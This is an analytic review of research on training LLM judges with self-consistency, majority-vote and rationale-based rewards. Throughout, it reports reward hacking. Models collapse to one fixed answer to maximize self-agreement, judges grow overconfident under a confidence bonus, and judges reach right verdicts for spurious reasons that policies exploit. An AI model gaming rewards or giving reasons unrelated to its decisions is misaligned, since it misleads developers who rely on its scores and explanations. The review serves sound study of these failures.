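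The top row of the table matters most because every memory starts with a single entry. If the untrained model labels a pair −1, the memory is −1, and the best possible vote of +1 only brings the sum to zero. Under the published rule, the first label therefore can't flip directly. It stands until all eight verdicts oppose it, and even then the result is an abstention. Suppose the judge improves until it is right 80% of the time on a pair that started with the wrong label. The probability that all eight verdicts are right is then 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In the other 83% of cases, the reward pushes the judge back towards its original mistake.

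(The paper's formula for the memory divides by one less than the number of entries, while its pseudo-code divides by the number of entries. The figures here follow the pseudo-code. The formula would make a one-sided memory even harder to overturn.)

GRPO can magnify the small bonus for similar rationales. When all eight verdicts match the pseudo-label, they all earn +1, so without the bonus the pair would give no training signal. If four of the eight rationales earn the extra 0.1, the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.05, and dividing by it gives those four an advantage of +1 and the other four −1. On such a pair, the judge learns only to write rationales that resemble its other rationales. As the judge becomes more consistent, these pairs make up more of the training.

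### Results against training on labels

Liang and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B on preference pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection with human labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two rows each show the full method with one part removed.

| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | PPE Preference | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 81.6 | 63.8 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 | 70.9 |
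| GRPO on human labels | 85.4 | 65.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.4 | 72.5 |
| GRPO on plain majority votes | 85.3 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the rationale bonus | 84.9 | 64.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 85.6 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 56.9 | 73.5 |
| ConsistRM without the current vote | 85.5 | 64.1 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 72.3 |
| ConsistRM without the memory | 84.3 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 70.4 |

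ConsistRM beats training on human labels by one point. Nearly half of its combined lead comes from PPE Preference, which records human votes rather than correctness, and its lead on JudgeBench amounts to about five pairs. The paper lists the same 8B judge twice, and the second listing is 0.9 points higher on RM-Bench and 1.0 lower on JudgeBench, so a one-point difference on a single benchmark means little. More persuasively, ConsistRM led on average for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 1.6 points. It also led by 2.4 points at 8B and 4.5 at 4B on a separate benchmark of code preferences.

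These comparisons don't show that pseudo-labels are better than human labels, because the judge trained on human labels received no bonus for its rationales. Without that bonus, ConsistRM scored 72.2% at 8B, compared with 72.5% for human labels, and 70.3% at 4B, compared with 69.8%. The two sources of labels were therefore about equally useful in this experiment. The paper doesn't test human labels combined with the rationale bonus, which would be the natural comparison.

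Removing the memory lowered the judge's score by 3.2 points, leaving it slightly worse than the untrained model. Without the memory, the judge was trained on plain majority votes plus the rationale bonus, and it scored 1.3 points lower than with plain majority votes alone. With the memory, the bonus added 1.3 points. Rewarding similar rationales may help when the pseudo-labels are steady but hurt when they drift, though each figure appears to come from a single run.

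In the version without the current vote, only the memory counts, so under the published rule the first label can never change. By that rule, this judge trained entirely on fixed labels from the untrained model. It scored 72.3%, almost the same as the judge trained on human labels. Much of ConsistRM's gain may therefore come from teaching the model to reproduce its own first judgments more reliably.

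Liang and colleagues also tried replacing the rationale bonus with a reward for confidence, measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. With the 4B model, the average over RewardBench and JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 65.4% or 65.5%, depending on which tokens the measure included. Both scores are more than a point below that of the same judge with no bonus. They attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the judge became overconfident and its outputs became more alike.

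The paper presents reduced position bias as a further benefit. On RewardBench, the 4B judge trained on human labels was right in both answer orders on 71.4% of pairs, and ConsistRM on 74.2%. Their scores in the standard single-order test were nearly equal, at 80.0% and 80.3%. If those scores are close to each judge's average over the two orders, ConsistRM changed its verdict when the order was swapped on about 12% of pairs, compared with 17% for the label-trained judge, but was wrong in both orders on about 14%, compared with 11%. As in the J1 experiment, the verdicts that stopped changing with the order seem to have become right and wrong in nearly equal numbers.

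### Where the human labels still came in

The reward used no human labels, but the choice of training data did. Before training, the team had the model judge each pair eight times and removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This left 12,098 pairs for the 8B model and 13,236 for the 4B model. The filter required labels because agreement among the eight verdicts doesn't show whether they are correct.

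The filter probably made the pseudo-labels less accurate, since it removed pairs on which the majority was certain to be right, so it didn't leak the correct answers into the reward. But it also concentrated the training on pairs that the judge had not mastered. A developer with only unlabelled pairs would need another way to do this. One option would be to remove all unanimous pairs, but that would also remove the pairs on which the judge is confidently wrong, which the published experiment kept.

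The appendix reports how often the pseudo-labels matched the human labels during training.

| Training step | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 320 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct pseudo-labels | 80.25% | 83.45% | 87.31% | 88.25% | 91.50% |

This is the best evidence for the method. The reward contained no information about the human labels, so what the judge learned from some pairs must have improved its verdicts on others. But the rise is larger than expected from the published rule. With 64 pairs per step, 320 steps cover less than two passes through the data, and by then a wrong first label could have changed only after a unanimous vote against it. The judge may have produced many such votes, the count may leave out abstentions, or the code may differ from the formula.

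The last reported figure also comes only about 40% of the way through training, which takes roughly 760 to 830 steps over four passes through the data. The benchmark scores show that the judge still worked when training ended, but not whether its pseudo-labels had kept improving, levelled off or started to get worse.

In another test, Liang and colleagues removed the pairs with wrong pseudo-labels and retrained the judge. The average score fell from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the wrong labels evidently did little damage in this run, at least to benchmark accuracy. The team did not train a policy against the judge, so the risk of reward hacking remains unknown.

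### Majority votes as rewards for solving problems

The plain majority vote in the comparison comes from research on models that solve problems, where experiments have run for longer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and rewarded answers that matched the most common one. They trained on a benchmark's questions without the answer key. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On several benchmarks, a single answer from the trained model was right more often than a majority vote of the untrained one, so the model had done more than learn to repeat its own majority answers.

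Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers used as pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and the model writes 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The pseudo-label is 3, so the two 3s wrongly receive a reward. The other six answers receive none, just as they would with the correct label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

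When a judge chooses between only two answers, a wrong pseudo-label makes all eight rewards wrong, because every wrong verdict earns credit and every right verdict loses it. The rewards can therefore be no more accurate than the pseudo-labels, which started at about 80% accuracy in ConsistRM. TTRL's six main models changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points on GPQA, where each question has four options, compared with gains of 7.0 to 40.3 points on a set of mathematics problems with open answers. The small number of options may help explain this difference, but GPQA also demands specialist knowledge, so it may not be the main reason.

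Zuo and colleagues trained on small sets of questions and reported no decline with well-chosen settings. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on larger sets. On DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 mathematics problems, the model at first improved as fast as one trained on the true answers. It peaked after some 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the other model's final performance, and then collapsed. Its reward for self-agreement jumped at the same time, because it had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward, since a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself.

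Later experiments found the same strategy in other models. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on majority votes came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model was asked, after 846 steps, for the mass of sugar in a solution. It worked out the correct 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, and it received the full reward because all its other attempts also gave 0.

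Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, studied rewards for a model's confidence in its own text and left majority voting for later work. Their untuned base models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, some to below their starting level, though one mathematics model kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following the answer format more reliably. The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal a change of direction in an argument. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. These results match ConsistRM's failed confidence bonus more closely than its pseudo-labels.

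In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared both types of reward and found a rise followed by a fall with every method. They attribute this to the rewards sharpening the preferences a model already has, which works as long as the model's more confident answers are also more often correct. The decline came at different times under different settings and was avoided only on small sets of questions. With few questions, a model can reach agreement by settling on a separate answer to each, as Shafayat and colleagues saw on AIME. When there are thousands of new questions, it is easier for the model to learn to give the same answer to all of them.

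For a pairwise judge, the equivalent of always answering "1" is always choosing the first answer. ConsistRM did not learn to do this. It scored 56.9% on JudgeBench, which requires the right verdict in both answer orders, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. Voting over up to 16 judgments also kept improving the 4B judge's accuracy, so its verdicts still varied. These results don't rule out a consistent preference for longer answers, because swapping the answers would not expose it.

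ConsistRM's memory may have prevented a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies: stopping early with the help of a small labelled set, training on the easiest third of the problems, and taking the pseudo-labels from the untrained model instead of the current one. Each helped, and the fixed labels gave about the same performance as the changing ones. ConsistRM's memory has nearly the same effect as fixed labels, because the untrained model's first label is so hard to overturn. But this makes its first mistakes equally hard to overturn. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly argues that later safeguards reduce the tendency of errors to confirm themselves but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

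### When wrong pseudo-labels cancel out

More samples don't solve the problem because, as with DeepSeek-GRM, they only bring the vote closer to the judge's more frequent verdict, right or wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that developers generally can't identify wrong majorities without outside information, because a firm majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with question difficulty, so self-agreement is least reliable on the questions for which human labels are hardest to get.

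This analysis treats each question separately and cannot explain why TTRL's model improved beyond its own majority answers or why ConsistRM's pseudo-labels became more accurate. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to the whole model. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. So a wrong label has little effect on its own question, and wrong labels do harm mainly when many push the model in the same direction.

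In one batch of 256 mathematics problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76. The combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those 76. So in the worked example above, the judge's next vote on the wrong pair could well improve, despite that pair's own contribution to the update, if the judge learned something relevant from the other 63 pairs in the batch.

Wilson and colleagues then compared random errors in the rewards with an equal number of errors that depended on response length. When they reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the average update kept its direction. When they reversed 20% according to length, the similarity between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At 31%, the similarity was −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

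Self-agreement, as used in a method like ConsistRM, can improve a judge if the judge's majority verdict is usually right and its mistakes have little in common. The judge then becomes more reliable on pairs it already tends to get right, and what it learns from them can correct some of its mistakes on other pairs. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a preference for long answers, training on the pseudo-labels reinforces that preference on every pair where it decides the vote.

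Judges are at more risk here than problem solvers because their well-known biases for length, position and confident wording apply to any pair, while wrong solutions to different mathematics problems seldom have much in common. ConsistRM's training also revisits each pair four times with largely unchanged labels, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when questions are repeated in this way. However, removing the wrong pseudo-labels made no real difference to ConsistRM's scores, which suggests that its errors mostly cancelled out on that data.

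Even in favourable conditions, training on true labels worked better than training on majority votes. Over 20 steps, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Wilson and colleagues' model on 500 problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, measured by a vote among 64 answers. Training on the correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The two methods' updates pointed in almost the same direction at each step, but the small differences added up.

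Before relying on self-agreement, a developer can check the condition with a few hundred labelled pairs, measuring how often the majority verdict is wrong and whether the wrong verdicts tend to favour the longer answer or the first one. The same pairs could later help the developer decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of their training data with true answers was enough to identify when performance peaked.

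### FairJudge: agreement between scores and comparisons

A judge can also give contradictory verdicts when the format of the task changes. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3 to assess two shortened versions of a sentence. It scored them 8 and 6 separately, but called them a tie when it compared them directly. Yang and colleagues trained a judge to avoid such contradictions. It first learned to imitate good judgments, then to prefer judgments that ignored length, order and formatting, and was finally trained using GRPO with what the paper calls a consistency reward.

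The main text describes this as a reward for reaching equivalent verdicts in both formats. According to the formula in the appendix, though, the reward compares each judgment with reference scores for the two answers. A pairwise verdict earns 2 if it names the answer with the higher reference score, or declares a tie when the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. A separate score earns

reward = 2 − |reference score − judge's score|,

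with a minimum of 0. A judge that satisfies both rules will agree with itself across formats, because both of its outputs match the same reference. FairJudge is therefore closer to J1 than to ConsistRM, and its reward is as good as its reference scores. A reward for agreement alone would have been easy to exploit. A judge could have earned it in full by giving every answer a 7 and calling every pair a tie.

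The full training raised agreement between the two formats from 60.6 to 65.5% for an 8B model, on a benchmark built the same way as the training data. Leaving out GRPO, the last stage, lowered the judge's agreement with human annotators on another test set from 76.8 to 74.5%, so that stage seems to have improved the judge's verdicts. The paper doesn't report agreement between formats without it, so it's hard to say how much the consistency reward improved consistency. Even after all three stages, the judge's comparisons contradicted its separate scores in about a third of cases.

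## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons: two experiments on rationales

Most of the judges described so far were rewarded for their verdicts regardless of what their rationales said. In February 2026, two teams measured how this kind of training affects rationales by comparing judges' reasons with a reference set. Both found that judges often reach the right verdict without giving the reference reasons. They then trained judges to get both the verdict and the reasons right, and those judges produced better policies by the teams' own measures. But this training rewards agreement with the reference set, and a judge can write down the expected reasons without having used them to decide.

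### Matching reasons one to one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen group built a test from HelpSteer3, the collection of human preferences that ConsistRM also used. HelpSteer3's annotators wrote comments explaining their choices. The team had GPT-5 split these comments into separate points, each naming a concrete problem in one of the answers, and drop anything vague, repeated or contradictory. The test has 1,000 pairs of answers, and each pair has three to seven of these points.

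The judge lists its reasons before giving a verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason that identifies the same problem with the same evidence scores 1, while a remark that something is illogical, with no indication of where, scores 0. Each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. For each pair, using the best possible matching,

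rationale consistency = sum of the match scores / number of human points,

and the final figure is the average over all pairs. In testing, every judge gives a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so a long list brings no advantage.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The human experts preferred answer B and made four points: A never names the product, A uses hashtags, A exceeds 100 characters, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's rationale included three of the four points, scoring 75%. o3-mini's included none. It instead listed B's strengths as its emojis, its clear labels, and a heading that describes the advertisements as under 100 characters. A policy trained against such a judge could get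 credit for the same heading however long its advertisements were.

Over the whole test, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. The measure is fairly stable. Replacing the model that does the matching hardly changed the scores, and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators.

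Wang and colleagues call the pattern "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well in training because it has a different goal and benefits from appearing to comply. Here it means only that a judge reaches the right verdict by a shortcut, such as favouring tidy formatting. The experiment gives no evidence that any judge intended to deceive.

### Multiplying the reasons by the verdict

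Wang and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 judges, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, using GRPO and the rule

reward = rationale score × verdict score.

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The rationale score is average precision, a measure from search engine research that gives more credit when good results come early in a list. Each matching reason contributes the share of reasons, up to and including it, that match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points. For example, if there are four human points and the first and third of the judge's five reasons match, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the score is 1.67/4, or 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, the shares are 1/4 and 2/5, and the score is 0.16.

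Under this rule, a correct verdict without any matching reason gets no reward, just like a wrong verdict. The rule also lets GRPO learn from pairs the judge always gets right, because eight correct judgments can still receive eight different rewards. One weakness is that adding a non-matching reason at the end of the list does not lower the reward, even if the reason is false. This gives the judge an incentive to keep adding guesses, and training did not limit the number of reasons. The tests fix the number, so they would not show whether the lists grew.

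| Training reward | Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency on creative writing |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Reasons × verdict | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. The reward for correct verdicts was almost the same as with the combined reward, so a developer tracking only that number would have missed the decline. Before training, 17.8% of the judge's reasons contained praise for one answer but no comparison with the other. Verdict-only training raised this to 62.0%, and the combined reward reduced it to 0.05%. Verdict-only training also made vague claims more common, such as that the code has a logical error somewhere. Wang and colleagues think that careful checking did little to raise the reward, so the judge came to rely on easier cues instead.

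The combined reward helped much less on unfamiliar material. It raised rationale consistency over the untrained model by 0.121 on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.014 on creative writing, where it mostly prevented a decline. Memorisation may explain part of the difference. Hong and colleagues found that, after some filtering, 918 of 1,553 validation pairs in HelpSteer3 also appear word for word in its training set. Unless a team removes these duplicates, a judge trained on HelpSteer3 may be tested on many pairs from its training data.

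The improvement on JudgeBench is harder to explain away, because the benchmark's labels depend on which answer is correct, not on anyone's reasons. Compared with verdict-only training, the combined reward raised the 14B judge's score from 70.0% to 79.1% and the 30B judge's from 75.7% to 82.0%, which is about 32 and 22 more correct verdicts on the 350 pairs. On RM-Bench, both judges gained two to three points.

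The team also trained a policy against each version of the 30B judge for 90 steps and tested it on the second version of Arena-Hard. The combined reward raised the policy's score from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts and from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing. The confidence intervals overlap for hard prompts but not for creative writing. Part of either gain may reflect the preferences of Arena-Hard's own judge.

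A further run that rewarded only the rationale failed. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. A judge can evidently learn to produce the reasons people gave without basing its verdicts on them.

### Spurious correctness and the collapse of a policy

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a simpler test. A meta-judge reads a reference rationale, picks out the decisive reason and checks whether the judge's rationale identifies it. In the paper's illustration, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge prefers the right answer because it has bullet points, while the reference prefers it because it is kind. The verdict is right, but the meta-judge rejects the rationale. The paper defines

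spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a rejected rationale / all correct verdicts

and a fidelity score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale pass:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

The team, mostly from Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, compared RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B had learned to judge from verdict rewards alone, while Qwen3-14B is a general model with no special training as a judge. The table gives percentages.

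| Benchmark | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The two judges are nearly equally accurate. Lai and colleagues then used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy earned +1 if its answer won and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the fixed one lost automatically.

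The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern of rising reward and worsening performance with scalar reward models.

Lai and colleagues blame the unsound reasons. If a judge often prefers an answer for its formatting, a policy can win by improving the formatting. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the judges also differ in size, base model and training data, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy. In the RRM team's experiment, a different policy improved steadily with RRM-32B as its judge.

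### Training judges to pass both tests

R-Align, the training method, gives a better comparison because it and its control start from the same models. R-Align gives a judgment a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and the meta-judge accepts the rationale, and 0 otherwise. The control gives a reward of 1 for any correct verdict.

For the 14B judge, verdict-only training raised spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. For the 8B judge, verdict-only training lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and R-Align lowered it to 34.6%. So verdict-only training doesn't always make the reasons worse, but it never improved them much in these experiments.

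Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy and averaged the policy's scores on eight benchmarks. With 8B judges, the average was 58.1 when the judge was untrained, 57.6 when it was trained on verdicts alone and 59.7 when it was trained with R-Align. Verdict-only training thus made the 8B judge slightly less useful as a reward.

The results differ between two kinds of benchmark, which the overall average doesn't show. A program can check the answers on five of the eight benchmarks, and language models grade the other three. The table gives the average for each group, calculated from the published scores.

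| Judge that supplied the reward | Five checkable benchmarks | Three graded by language models | All eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (policy before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

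All six trained policies scored lower on the checkable benchmarks than the policy did before training. The policy trained with the 8B verdict-only judge lost the most. At both sizes, policies trained with R-Align judges lost less than those trained with verdict-only judges, which supports the method. But the policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge still dropped 5.1 points on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and it did worse on the checkable benchmarks overall than the policy trained with the untrained 8B judge. R-Align's lead over the untrained 8B judge comes entirely from benchmarks graded by a language model.

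### Seven judges behind the correlation

On HelpSteer3, the paper finds that a judge's fidelity score correlates at 0.95 with the average score of the policy it trained, while its accuracy correlates at only 0.37. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.) Developers could therefore use fidelity to choose a judge without first training a policy with each candidate.

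These figures come from only about seven judges, the six in the table above and RRM-32B. The paper doesn't list the RRM policy's average score, but a score of about 54.8 would reproduce both published correlations. That is slightly above the policy's score before training, so the score may have been measured before the worst of the collapse.

Most of the contrast between accuracy and the fidelity score depends on one judge, RRM-32B. Among the other six, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates with the policy's average at 0.81 and the fidelity score at 0.90. The fidelity score still predicts better on all three benchmarks, but the six judges are only two models, each in three versions. On the five checkable benchmarks alone, the correlations fall to 0.42 for accuracy and 0.32 for the fidelity score, though with so few judges neither figure is strong evidence.

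Unlike accuracy, the fidelity score did identify the judge whose policy collapsed. Avoiding one such judge may matter more to a developer than ranking the good ones correctly. But one collapse is too few to show whether the score identifies such judges in general.

An outside test was less favourable to R-Align's verdicts. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the released 8B judge on other benchmarks, where it scored 72.8% on RM-Bench and 48.6% on JudgeBench. A Qwen3-8B judge they had trained on verdicts alone scored 73.5% and 48.3%. The two judges had different training data, but there is no sign that learning to match reference reasons made R-Align better at choosing the right answer.

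### A reference is another standard of agreement

The reference can omit a sound reason. In the advertising example, the user's "count limit 100" might have meant 100 words. Answer A's four advertisements total about 65 words, so they would be within that limit. A judge that read the request this way would lose credit for not reporting a violation.

A further problem with R-Align's references is that Google's Gemini-3-Pro both wrote them and graded the judges against them in the benchmark. It was also one of the judges tested, and had the lowest spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE Preference. GPT-5 with reasoning had 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%. Gemini-3-Pro may be the best judge, but it would also have an advantage if, as grader, it was more likely to accept rationales similar to its own.

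For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro summarised the comments of three human reviewers, so those references have an independent basis. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference come with labels only, so Gemini-3-Pro was told which answer had won and asked to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was instructed to explain how minor factors such as tone or brevity justified the label. When it judged PPE Preference without seeing the labels, it disagreed with them on 37% of the pairs. So for many pairs, the rationale that other judges had to match defended a verdict Gemini-3-Pro would probably have rejected.

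Lai and colleagues had people regrade the rationales for 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts. Gemini-3-Pro's grades agreed well with theirs (F1 of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). But the human graders, like Gemini-3-Pro, compared each rationale with the reference. Their agreement therefore shows that Gemini-3-Pro can recognise a match, but not whether the reference is right.

The paper acknowledges that strict matching could penalise a valid alternative reason, but argues that this seldom happens. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rarely fail the test, so it concludes that the reasons behind good preference data must be fairly objective. The argument has some force, because models from different companies would not converge on arbitrary references. But they could also converge because they learned similar habits. The 32B RM-R1 judge that first imitated rationales from Claude and o3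 had a spurious correctness of 32.9% on HelpSteer3, compared with 50.7% for the version built on a reasoning model, though their accuracies were only two points apart. It is hard to tell whether imitating strong commercial models improved the judge's reasons or merely made them resemble Gemini's.

The share of correct verdicts found to rest on wrong reasons also depends partly on the measure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared the main points in a judge's critique with those in the human comments on HelpSteer3. By that standard, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of its correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues, using a different measure, found 12% for the same model and dataset. Comparisons between judges on one test are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

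Sun and colleagues do without a reference. Their method, DeCert, breaks a rationale into separate claims and uses language models to score it on three things: whether the claims are supported by evidence, whether they cover the important differences between the answers, and whether together they justify the verdict. The overall score is

quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3),

so one bad score pulls down the total. A rationale with 0.9 for soundness, 0.9 for coverage and 0.1 for support gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.63. When several judgments of a pair all reach the correct verdict, the judge learns to prefer the best-argued one to the worst-argued one.

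Training Qwen3-8B with DeCert instead of on verdicts alone, using the same data, raised its score from 73.5% to 76.2% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 52.0% on JudgeBench. The model's rationales also came closer to the points humans made in HelpSteer3, although DeCert had not used those points as references. So judging a rationale on its merits leads to some of the same improvements as comparing it with human reasons.

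But without a reference, the result depends on the models that do the checking. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini-2.5-Pro assessed 49 critiques that people had marked as sound or unsound. It was right on 73% of them when it worked alone and on 92% when it compared their main points with human comments. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small and DeCert's checks are more elaborate, but the gap suggests that human comments supply information that a grading model can't easily provide itself.

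### Learning from written feedback

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also offers a less strict reward. A wrong verdict gets 0 and a correct one gets 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points overlap enough with the human ones. A correct verdict with an unusual but valid reason therefore still gets most of the reward, whereas it would get nothing under the multiplied reward.

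The team measured overlap by F1, which penalises both missing and superfluous points. They rejected a measure that counted only how many human points the judge covered, because it tended to cause reward hacking. The multiplied reward tolerates extra reasons at the end of a list, which might lead to similar hacking.

Removing the bonus lowered a 7B judge's average over seven tests from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Giving the bonus for wrong verdicts as well resulted in an average of 62.8%. Rewarding good reasons worked better when the verdict also had to be correct, which is consistent with the failed run that rewarded rationales alone.

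Few datasets contain human comments, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the reward on pairs without comments. If that model stayed fixed, it became less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training. Updating it at every step on the pairs with comments kept it accurate. The same problem could affect any fixed meta-judge, including R-Align's, because the judge can drift towards rationales that the meta-judge assesses inaccurately.

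The judge with the bonus did better than the verdict-only judge in a test with a policy trained for 100 steps. The policy's answers on Arena-Hard won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model graders. The answers were also shorter, so the advantage didn't come from length.

Hong and colleagues train a judge on written feedback without turning that feedback into a reward. The judge, called the student, learns from a teacher, which is a copy of itself that also sees an annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of the preference. In one example, the annotator had called an answer difficult to read. The teacher put almost all its probability on "Readability" as the next criterion, while the student spread its probability across several. The student thus gets a specific correction when it chooses what to assess.

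The annotator's sentence helps more at some tokens than at others. Sometimes it widens the teacher's choice to several suitable criteria. At other points it narrows the choice to one word, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the student then memorises the word without learning the idea. They left out the 70% of tokens where the feedback narrowed the choice most. For a 30B judge, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 from 80.2% to 82.5%, compared with 80.3% for verdict-only training. Without this selection, written feedback had no average advantage over verdict-only training, because losses on other questions cancelled out the gains on subjective ones.

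The team then used the judges to pick the best of eight creative-writing answers in a knockout tournament, and another language model compared the winners with fixed reference answers. The verdict-only judge's picks won 55.6% of the time, and those of the judge trained on selected tokens won 63.2%. This tests how well the judges choose among existing answers, but it provides little evidence about reward hacking because no policy had a chance to adapt to the judges. The method also depends on the comments, since an annotator who writes only that one answer is better gives the teacher no useful information.

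### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

All these methods assess the text of the rationale. A rationale could be true, complete and close to the human one, yet have no effect on the decision.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with small models that solve puzzles. They cut off a model's reasoning after each token, forced it to answer, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is

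causal importance = (1/T) × the sum over k of D(p(k), p(T)),

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, p(k) is the probability of the answer after k of them, and D is a measure of distance that equals 0 when the two probabilities are the same. A model that is already 95% sure before it starts reasoning, and stays that sure throughout, scores almost 0.

The team trained a 3B Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them, and 18 ended below 0.1. On 17, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well. On the other puzzles, reasoning added 18 points of accuracy. So rewarding correct answers seems to preserve the link between reasoning and answer mainly where the model needs the reasoning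 to succeed.

This experiment did not include judges, but they may be at greater risk. Yu and colleagues preferred puzzles with more than two possible answers, while a pairwise judge has only two and can often pick the better one on a first impression. On hard chat questions, the RRM team's non-reasoning judge was more accurate than its reasoning judge, which suggests that those verdicts don't always require reasoning.

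There is also some direct evidence that judges adjust their reasons to fit a cue. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed the labels on pairs of summaries but not the text, and found that the judges' explanations shifted towards the misleading labels.

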